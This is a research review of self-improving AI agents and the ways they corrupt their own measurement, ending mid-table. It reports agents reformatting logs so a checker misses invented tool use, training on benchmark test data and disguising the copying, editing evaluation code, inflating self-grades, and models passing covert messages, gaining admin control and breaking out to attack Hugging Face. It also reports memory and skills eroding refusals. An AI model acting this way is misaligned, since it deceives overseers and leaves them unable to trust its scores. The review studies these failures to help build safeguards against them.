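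Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. The second edit replaced the markers with log entries in a different format, and a comment in the code describes it only as a format change. The checker still searched for the old markers, found none in the model's text, and recorded no invented tool use, even though the agent was still inventing it. A loop that selects by score would still choose version 114 over version 96.

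Zhang and colleagues found that the agent hacked more often when it could see the checking code, though they give no rates. Hiding the checker therefore helped somewhat, but it was not enough here because the checker depended on evidence that the agent's own code produced.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in ACES, a system that generates varied programming puzzles. In ACES, one language model wrote puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The writing model began to start its code with comments listing impressive skills, and the labelling model copied the list, so a collection of simple scripts appeared diverse. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before showing the code to the labelling model. An equivalent fix for the Darwin Gödel Machine might be to have the sandbox, which the agent cannot edit, log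 every command that runs.

Sakana AI credits the archive with exposing version 114, because it preserves every change for people to read. That works well enough when a perfect score draws attention to a short edit. An edit that adds two points to the score would be much harder to spot among several hundred lines of ordinary improvements.

### An audit of real runs

Wang and colleagues looked for such edits in the published records of five systems. They label each case by the operation that goes wrong and the obligation that the edit breaks. They call the five operations roles. Execution runs a version, evaluation turns its output into a score, and selection decides which versions to keep. Recording writes down versions, results and decisions, and propagation supplies versions, records and memory to later rounds. The table lists the seven obligations, with invented examples.

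| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it | A speed test times a program that does no work |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The harness saves an accuracy of 40% as 100% |
| Procedural integrity | Calculations and decisions follow the prescribed procedure | A new scoring script skips a required step |
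| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent reads the held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required contents | An edit rewrites a protected test file |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the version and run it names | The harness files a parent's score under its child |
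| Required-set completeness | Everything needed for a judgement is present | The harness leaves failed tasks out of the average |

Under this scheme, the missing markers of version 114 would probably count as a recording failure that damaged a protected artifact.

Real edits do not come with verified labels, so the researchers created their own test cases. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, which searches for better agent workflows, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. The two edits in a pair belonged in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one of them broke an obligation. Because GPT-5.6 wrote both, an auditor cannot succeed merely by recognising its coding style. The test set has 1,765 examples for judging a given edit and 1,801 for finding tampering within a whole change.

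Most of the auditors were language models. When the researchers asked whether a specific edit was tampering, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 89.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was harder for auditors to search for bad edits without being shown where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 86.7% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the benign ones. Luna caught 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about a thirtieth of the cost. A small model the researchers trained for the job caught 83.4%, but it also flagged 81.2% of the benign edits. None of the auditors explained well what had gone wrong. In the search task, even the best of them named the right role for only 53.3% of the planted cases.

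Wang and colleagues then ran Luna, the cheap option, over the real records. These came from the three systems above, from ADAS, which writes new agent designs as code, and from ScientistOne, a research system that edits its task files and shared settings but not its own harness.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best version | Most common role |
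|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to reconcile with the account given by Zhang and colleagues, who built it. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it generated, and the edits they saw were mostly aimed at better coding.

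Part of the explanation is that an edit counts as a finding if it breaks an obligation, whether or not the model meant to cheat or the score rose. An agent that carelessly drops failed runs while tidying its log has made such an edit, even if its score then falls. This definition makes sense for an auditor, who can read code but not motives. The comment in version 114, for example, was only about the format. But the word "tampering" suggests more than the audit measured, and 63.1% is not the share of rounds in which the system cheated to raise its score.

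Error may be another part. The 6.3% is a rate per benign edit, and a round can contain many edits. If a round has $k$ harmless edits and the auditor wrongly flags each of them independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-(1-0.063)^k.$$

With 5 harmless edits the chance is 28%, and with 15 it is 62%, so false alarms alone could in principle produce figures like those in the table. They probably don't account for everything, because the planted benign edits sat in places where tampering was plausible, and ordinary edits should set off fewer alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases of tampering, which suggests that some real tampering went uncounted. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, but the main text gives no error rate for them. Until someone publishes one, the percentages are best read as a rough guide to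 where to look. Even the ranking of the systems is uncertain, because a system that makes bigger changes in each round gives the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm.

HyperAgents could not alter its official evaluator, yet 59% of the audit's findings about it concern evaluation. The audit assigns roles to code by what it does, regardless of which component it belongs to, so many of these findings may concern evaluation code that the program wrote for its own use. Faults in that code could give the program a wrong measure of its progress without changing its official score.

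In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of the findings carried by the final best versions date from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100. At 1.18 findings per round, though, a line of only three average ancestors would be enough to accumulate 3.5. The 3.5 figure therefore shows only that selection by score did not remove the tampering, not that tampering helped a version win.

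A loop can improve without being able to change how it is measured. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a design that keeps the model, evaluator and benchmark procedure fixed and lets the system edit only the parts of the harness its designers have opened to changes. Pass rates still rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Shah and Kathrotia would also prevent the system from editing the audit logs and the harness's own permissions.

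### Training on the test

A system that cannot change the grader can still cheat through what it submits. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to turn a raw language model into a useful one by further training, a job AI companies normally assign to teams of engineers. These agents changed another model's weights instead of their own, but a system that retrains itself would have the same incentives to cheat. Each agent received a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics chip. It could choose any method, but it was not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, modify the evaluation code or submit a different model.

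In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent running on Codex changed the evaluation code to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it had. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and had a language model inspect every run for cheating. Any run it flagged received only the untrained model's score.

The agents usually showed that they knew the rules. In one run, Claude noticed that the finished version of its model was good at the task, reread the instructions and went back to the base version. The judge still raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 put ten copies of all 448 questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, into its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 copied benchmark problems into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, making the copying harder to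 see. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted another developer's finished model and acknowledged this in a note in its script.

Some violations look more like mistakes. The developers of BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, had published its evaluation data under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The same agent also had a key to OpenAI's models that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. It noted this restriction about two and a half hours into one run, but around the seventh hour, after a series of failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the agent's context by then. If so, the agent's early compliance did not reliably predict its behaviour later in the same run.

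Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score (23.2%) and the most flags (12 in 84 runs), and Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second at 21.6% with no flags. The judge can also flag legitimate runs or miss cheating, so an agent that hides its copying well might receive fewer flags than it should.

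### How common it has become

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent evidence of reward hacking in general, so only some of its cases involve a tampered measurement. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The evaluation organisation METR found that Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of programming tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

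Those rates come from tests that gave agents an opportunity to tamper with the measurement, and they don't carry over to everyday use. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found both often, but severe cases appeared in just under 2% of the transcripts.

It is also unclear whether the problem grows with capability. Cursor found that it generally does, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, another benchmark, found the same pattern except among Claude models, while SpecBench found less hacking in more capable models. Rogero is more confident that the methods are becoming more sophisticated. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where agents had been looking up answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

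Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect. In a 2025 METR test, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and with a request not to cheat. It rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Shah and Kathrotia found a similar problem with a rule that wasn't about cheating. They let a system add written advice to its own instructions, and it added a rule never to finish without testing its changes. On 20 held-out tasks, the number of runs that ended without a proper check rose from three to six. In a different version that enforced the rule in code, no runs ended that way.

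Enforcing rules in code works only if the system can't tamper with that code, which is becoming harder to guarantee. Rogero reports that OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

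## Systems that write their own tests

Keeping the grader out of an agent's reach only works if a grader exists. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that most tasks from real use come without one. A SWE-bench problem comes with tests, but a request to make the office mail filter handle invoices better does not, and a loop cannot select edits until somebody writes the tests. Good tests take a lot of expert time. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for a cleaner version of the benchmark, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a correct solution. The cleaner version kept 500 tasks, and a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

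An agent that keeps rewriting a program needs tests to protect what already works. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a method called heuristic learning, in which a coding agent improves a rule-based program by studying its failures, editing the rules, and storing old successes as tests and replays. OpenAI's Codex used this method to raise its program's score on the Atari game Breakout from 387 to the maximum of 864. The agent also maintains the tests, because a person can hardly write a new specification after every edit. Weng warns that if a test is too narrow, the program learns to exploit it.

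The score can also lose its meaning when the agent hasn't broken any rule or tampered with a fixed evaluator. Suppose an agent writes a program, and then its tests, on the assumption that the paddle always moves on command. The program passes, but in the real game the controls sometimes stick and the paddle arrives late. The tests can't reveal this mistake because they share the program's assumption.

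### Ten rounds with editable tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) measures the verifier–deployment gap, the difference between an agent's own test results and its performance in a hidden evaluation. Seven language models each worked on five Atari games. Each run started with a weak game-playing program and a first set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1, typically the share of tests that the program passed. The researchers then measured the final program's average score over 30 complete games, which included hidden changes such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous move. The agent never saw these results.

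The final self-score was 0.70 or more in all 35 combinations of model and game, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs had a self-score of 1.00 in every game.

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Programs worse than random (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 3 |
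| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 2 |

The count of 15 looks slightly worse than it is. Six of those programs lost every point at Pong, but random play loses nearly every point too. A self-score of 1.00 also means only that the program passed all the tests, not that it will score any particular number of points. The agents got their feedback from their own tests, whereas Weng's agent also had real game scores and videos. Its Breakout program reached 864, while the best result here averaged 19.1, under harder conditions. The figures show how little the self-scores indicated about actual play, but they don't establish how well such agents can play at best.

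Guo and colleagues distinguish between failing to discover a good program and failing to retain one. In most of the Pong runs, the agent apparently never found a program that could play, yet its tests passed. A run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Breakout shows the failure to retain. Its score rose to 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate stayed near 1.00. Failing to retain is more serious for a system that should accumulate improvements, because the system loses skill it already had.

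The paper also concludes that weaker models tend to damage good programs while stronger ones are more stable, but its figures don't clearly support this. In one comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5's programs finished 9.5 points below their peak, while MiniMax-M2.7's finished only 2.3 points below theirs. However, MiniMax-M2.7's programs scored far lower, so they had much less room to fall.

Rules about the tests did not solve the problem. One rule let agents strengthen their tests but never weaken them, but an agent can obey it by adding harder tests of the wrong thing. Another required the program to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, four of six models had lower average scores under each rule than with no rule, although with three runs per model most of these differences could be noise.

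### The limit on a gate that sees only the agent's evidence

Could a cleverer acceptance rule get more out of the same tests? There is a limit, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of the evidence that the agent can see when an edit does no harm, and $P_-$ the distribution when the edit makes the system worse. Any gate amounts to a set $R$ of evidence on which it rejects. It wrongly rejects harmless edits with probability $\alpha = P_+(R)$ and wrongly accepts harmful ones with probability $\beta = 1 - P_-(R)$. Adding the two gives

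$$\alpha+\beta \;=\; 1-\big[P_-(R)-P_+(R)\big] \;\ge\; 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so the bracket cannot exceed it. (Zhou and colleagues' $\delta_t$ is the same distance, applied to the actions of two versions.) A randomised gate does no better, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of deterministic gates.

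Suppose the evidence is whether the program passes all of the agent's tests, and that 98% of harmless edits and 90% of harmful ones pass. The distance is 0.08, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.92. A gate that accepts every passing edit is exactly at this limit, because it rejects 2% of harmless edits and accepts 90% of harmful ones. If 70 out of 100 edits are harmful, the gate accepts 63 of them and about 29 harmless ones, so the harmful share falls from 70% of all edits to 68% of accepted edits. If an outside check instead passes 90% of harmless edits and 20% of harmful ones, the distance is 0.70 and the harmful share of accepted edits falls to 34%.

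The limit holds however much the agent reasons about its results, because reasoning over the same evidence cannot increase the distance, although new evidence can. The inequality does not specify how large the distance is in practice, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that an agent's own tests are always uninformative. Tests that played hundreds of full games under realistic conditions might separate good edits from bad ones quite well.

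### When the grade is also the reward

Training can reduce the distance towards zero. Africa and Ting (2026) study this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means raising a reward by manipulating how it is measured instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation and ignored natural rewards such as food.

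Their theoretical argument compares two choices. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, an honest attempt earns at most $r<1$ on average, and a manipulation that earns 1 is always available. A reward $k$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma<1$. Manipulating at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Making one honest attempt and then doing whatever pays best is worth at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

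$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r.$$

If honest work earns 0.2, manipulation is better by at least 0.8 at every step. This proof depends mainly on the assumption that manipulation always works, which holds when a model grades itself and the grade is the reward.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation. In the first condition, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward, and Llama's reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95. Its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 under the external score.

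On summarisation, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when grades determined the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so perhaps 0.37 of the inflation came from the link to reward. The rest may partly reflect the measure of accuracy, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. Inflation was smaller on sentiment, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades even though it got 75% of the answers right.

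If every answer gets the top grade, good and bad answers produce identical evidence, so the distance is zero and any gate's error rates add up to 1, as they would if it decided by coin toss. Africa and Ting found that separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation in these models but left them overconfident about their summaries. They caution that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence something else, such as whether people deploy it. Their models are small and old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger, newer ones.

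### A sealed outside check

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). It lets the agent keep its own tests and adds evidence from outside.

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. It remains free to use the tests for debugging.
2. The system runs both the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games. The agent can neither choose these games nor see them, and they play no part in the final measurement.
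3. Let $b$ be the current program's average score in this audit and $c$ the new program's. The system accepts the edit if $c \ge b-\max(m,\rho|b|)$, where $m$ is a minimum allowance for noise and $\rho$ is a fraction of the current score.
4. If the edit fails, the system restores the previous program and the previous tests together.
5. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the edit.

The audit is ordinary scoring code, with no second model or human judge. It matters that the audit returns only one bit, because a visible score would become another metric to optimise.

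On Breakout, the researchers compared three acceptance rules using four models and the same number of proposed edits.

| What decides whether to keep an edit | Average final score | Average drop from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every edit stays | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests, with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| The hidden outside check, with rollback | 15.4 | 0.4 |

All three reached similar peaks, so the gates helped by preventing losses. But the agent's own tests already produced about four fifths of the improvement once they could trigger a rollback. Either those tests were more informative than the headline result suggests, or rejecting edits helps almost regardless of the reason when most edits do harm. The outside check added only 1.5 points in what the paper calls a pilot. Its lead was much larger in a bigger comparison that did not equalise the number of edits: 30.0 against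 13.4 for Gemini-3-Flash and 15.2 against 7.2 for GPT-5.5. The outside check seems to help, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

Revealing the audit scores after a rejection lowered average performance for five of six models and left the sixth unchanged. If disclosure had no effect, the five averages that changed would all have fallen only one time in 32. The largest fall, from 35.1 to 12.7 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, is less reliable than its size suggests, because that model's results varied greatly across the sealed runs.

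The check can also be wrong. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second accepted edit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from 17.6 to 13.8. The system rejected all 19 later edits, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 in the audit. This prevented a collapse but also kept the harmful edit in place, so real performance stayed at 13.8.

A gate also can't help an agent that finds no improvements to keep. Across 12 further comparisons on three other games, performance rose with the gate in nine and fell in one. The two ties were both at Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without the gate, so rollback had no gains to preserve.

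Another weakness is that the allowance in step 3 lets small losses add up, because the system compares each edit with the current program and not with the best one so far. If $\rho$ is 10% and the minimum allowance is negligible, ten successive edits that each lose 10% would all pass, reducing a score of 20 to about 7. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that passing a gate with a tolerance does not prove steady improvement. It adds that anyone who reuses a hidden audit needs a separate argument that the audit stays valid, since each result influences later proposals.

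A deployed system sometimes changes the conditions under which it works. For example, a new pricing program can lead competitors to change their prices, which an audit on earlier market data would miss. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests for such effects in two simplified poker games and a set of simulated social environments. In 51 of 90 held-out cases, none of the updates that scored best with the verifier was among the best after deployment.

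### When a loop can run without a person

If self-written tests and hidden audits can both fail, someone has to decide which edits may go live without human approval. Wang and Qi (2026), who built an agent platform at the software company Uniphore, propose a rule for this in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*. An edit may go live without approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured how well its verifier agrees with a trusted one. If the agreement is too low or unknown, a person must approve the edit.

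Verifier strength, $\sigma$, is the Matthews correlation between the two sets of verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same answer, even one that happens to be right most of the time. In one test, a language model judged 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. The trusted check passed 38 of them and failed 42. The judge agreed on 30 of the passes and 38 of the failures, so it wrongly passed 4 attempts and wrongly failed 8. It therefore passed 34 in total and failed 46, which gives

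$$\sigma=\frac{30\times 38-4\times 8}{\sqrt{34\times 46\times 38\times 42}}\approx 0.70.$$

Its two error rates, 10% and 21%, add up to about 0.31. This is far better than the self-tests in the numerical example above, although these verdicts are on single attempts, not edits. The errors came from only three tasks, so the true strength could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

A verifier can also stop working without anyone noticing. The platform used a language model to score the diversity of training data, and the model was instructed to penalise data that came mostly from a few tasks. In the deployed setting it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. The same thing happened in 9 of 37 configurations, all with the smallest of three judge models, without any error message. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property the judge is meant to measure and checking that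 the score changes. In this case, replacing the vague instruction with a numerical limit fixed the fault.

Agents can write fairly strong verifiers with the right support. Zhang and Bai's Veritas harness gives the agent a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and principles for writing checks. On a customer-service benchmark, its verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Verifiers written with seven ordinary harnesses and the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73. The Veritas verifiers' mistakes were mostly rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

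The Atari study had the opposite fault, since weak programs passed its tests. A likely reason for the difference is that a Veritas verifier must be finished before any attempt exists, whereas the Atari agents could adjust their tests to suit their own programs. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried their verifiers inside a self-improvement loop.

Recoverability, the other half of Wang and Qi's rule, measures how easily the platform can undo a bad edit. They reran a fixed set of tasks after each undo and counted how many had the same outcome as before the edit. Restoring a saved prompt produced matching outcomes on 95% of tasks, the same as running the unchanged agent twice. When they hid the old prompt and had a model write an undo, three attempts matched on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, against 98% for an unchanged agent on those tasks. The gate rejected all three of these undos, so a platform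 that had lost the old version would have had to keep the edit.

Undoing an edit, even perfectly, does not undo the work done while it was live. Three accepted edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live. Of these tasks, 18 went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average score hardly changed. This is probably the paper's most useful result on predictability, because it measures how much behaviour can change while the score stays steady.

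There is less evidence for the rule as a whole. Weaker verifiers chose worse edits on average, but the effect was not statistically significant with 20 test tasks, and Wang and Qi estimate that confirming it would take about 220. The candidate edits were so similar in quality that even choosing at random lost little. Wang and Qi give no general minimum for $\sigma$, and they tested only prompt edits from start to finish. The platform lets prompts, tool definitions and skills change unattended but requires human approval for weight updates.

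### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Agents also eventually outgrow a fixed outside check. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so verification has to improve alongside it. People did most of the work of improving the team's own verification. When the team added a check on task quality and a monitor of agents' behaviour to its training on software repair, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

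Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) automate this step in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with one another. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. But each version also contains evaluators, such as a reviewer that judges the agents' research papers, so the system can edit the evaluators too.

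To keep the scores meaningful, the system divides a run into epochs and uses one frozen evaluator to grade every agent within an epoch. At the end of each epoch, it compares the frozen evaluator with newly evolved ones on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known correct verdicts. The system makes a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy and replaces the current evaluator only if a challenger's estimate is higher. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most $2\eta$, since the winner's estimate may be too high by $\eta$ and the loser's too low by $\eta$.

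When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score the old one produced. Without this step, the ranking of agents barely changed because the old scores outweighed the new ones. The system must then grade the old work again, so the gaps between checkpoints double as the run goes on. For the usual budget of 12,288 evaluations, this limits the regrading to about 25,000 scores, compared with about 75 million if the system regraded everything after every evaluation.

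The clearest argument for letting the evaluator evolve comes from a run with a fixed reviewer, which by the end accepted all 75 of the paper-writing agent's validation papers, so the score could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. With evolving reviewers, the best writer's papers won 40.5% of the verdicts from a panel of four automated reviewers, compared with 21.8% for a system with fixed evaluators. One panel member had evolved in the same run as the writer, but the other three also favoured the writer's papers.

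The gains in programming are less certain. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks and the fixed-evaluator version passed 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. In mathematical proof writing, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-built system averaged 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

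The evaluators still depend on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets them drift, and that even a good one limits them to distinctions its labels can express. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes an anchor that needs no known answers. Its system removes one desirable property from a response and checks that a candidate verifier ranks the original higher. This tests only for properties that a person or model has identified for removal.

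The paper-reviewing anchor had a gap of this kind because it contained only human-written papers. A reviewer that agreed with 88% of human decisions still accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The researchers then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds about equally, but its accuracy on human-written papers was only 80%. No human expert had read the AI-written papers, so the new reviewers were rewarded for rejecting them regardless of their quality.

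## What later versions inherit from earlier ones

Any gate lets some harmful edits through, whether it relies on the agent's own tests, a hidden audit or a person. An ordinary program that mishandles one request usually starts the next one unchanged, but a self-modifying system can save the mistake as part of itself, and every later version in that lineage then builds on it.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates this inheritance with a test environment that deletes everything after each task except the agent's library of skills, which are saved procedures it can reuse. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends a project's private settings files to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as the standard one. Many tasks later, the agent gets a request for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. It follows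 the saved skill and writes a script that sends the files out again. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods on 25 sequences of tasks. Each sequence mixed nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the new session. This was a stress test because so many of the tasks were malicious, and ordinary use should produce less harm. Checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when a later task retrieved it cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

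### How small risks add up

Suppose that each accepted edit has a 1% chance of silently removing a safeguard, such as a step that asks before deleting files, and that no later edit restores it. The safeguard survives one edit with probability 0.99 and 80 edits with probability $0.99^{80}$. The chance of losing it somewhere along the way is

$$1-0.99^{80}\approx 0.55.$$

The calculation assumes that the edits are independent, so surviving the first 79 does not change the chance of surviving the 80th. It also counts accepted edits within one lineage. In a branching system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, there are usually far fewer of these than rounds.

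Edits are probably not independent when the same model writes all of them. If half of all systems use a model that removes the safeguard in 2% of edits, and the other half use one that never does, the average rate is still 1%, but the chance of loss after 80 edits falls from 55% to 40%. Selection can raise the chance of loss. Suppose 1% of proposed edits remove the safeguard, and the loop accepts 60% of these because skipping the safeguard improves the score, but accepts 20% of other edits. Then 2.9% of accepted edits remove the safeguard, and the chance of loss after 80 accepted edits is about 91%.

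Restoring lost safeguards has the largest effect on whether later versions have them. If each edit has a 1% chance of removing a safeguard and a 10% chance of restoring a missing one, the probability that the safeguard is missing levels off at $0.01/(0.01+0.10)$, or about 9%, however long the system runs.

A safeguard can also weaken gradually. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent losing 1% of its safety compliance per generation would be about 40% less compliant after 50 generations, although no single step would set off an alarm. The survey argues that selection favours such losses when the score doesn't count safety, because "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". Flaws can enter from outside too. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that a corrupted benchmark can leave flaws in evolved agents,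 and that these flaws often persist after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

### Four routes to a less cautious agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic measurements of this kind of decline. It compares agents before and after self-modification along four routes: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

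For the first route, the researchers used Absolute-Zero, which trains a language model on coding problems that the model writes for itself. They tested four versions on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and the share of safe answers fell in all four, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two versions built for coding went from refusing just under a third of requests for malicious software to refusing 0.6% and 5.0%. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested regularly, the decline was gradual and could not be traced to any single step.

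The training problems contained nothing harmful, so the models did not learn this from bad examples. The researchers also trained one of the starting models to imitate the correct solutions that the original process had produced. This model gave safe answers to 52.25% of the requests, compared with 63.5% after the original training. The comparison shows that the training method affects how much caution the model loses. It doesn't establish Shao and colleagues' suspicion that the pressure to optimise is the root cause.

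The largest fall in refusals came through memory, without any change to the weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down general lessons. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the lessons in memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a second memory experiment, researchers gave seven models records of past actions and the customer ratings that followed. Without the records, none of the models behaved unsafely. With them, an automated judge counted unsafe responses in 14 of 40 cases for GPT-5 and 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, Gemini reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing, because earlier reassurance had received good ratings. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the figures don't measure how often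 an agent would build up such a misleading record by itself.

They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single run with only ten test queries at each check, but it suggests that accumulated memory can worsen behaviour abruptly, whereas training worsened it slowly.

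To study tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might first write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive and then have to unpack one that could contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these cases the saved tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent left out a check when using it. The experiment had no baseline, and agents without a saved tool might have made many of the same mistakes. It therefore shows that flawed tools are common but not how much reuse adds to the risk. Agents were also poor at vetting other people's code. The best of six models rejected 7.28% of software projects with hidden malicious code, and a prompt to assess each project's safety first raised this to 69.0%.

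For the workflow route, the researchers used AFlow, which spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a programming agent. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and had the model combine them into one answer. This helped with programming, but when given a malicious request, the model could choose the most detailed attempt, which was also the most harmful.

| Route | Safety measure | Before | After | After the remedy | Task score, before and after |
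|---|---|---|---|---|---|
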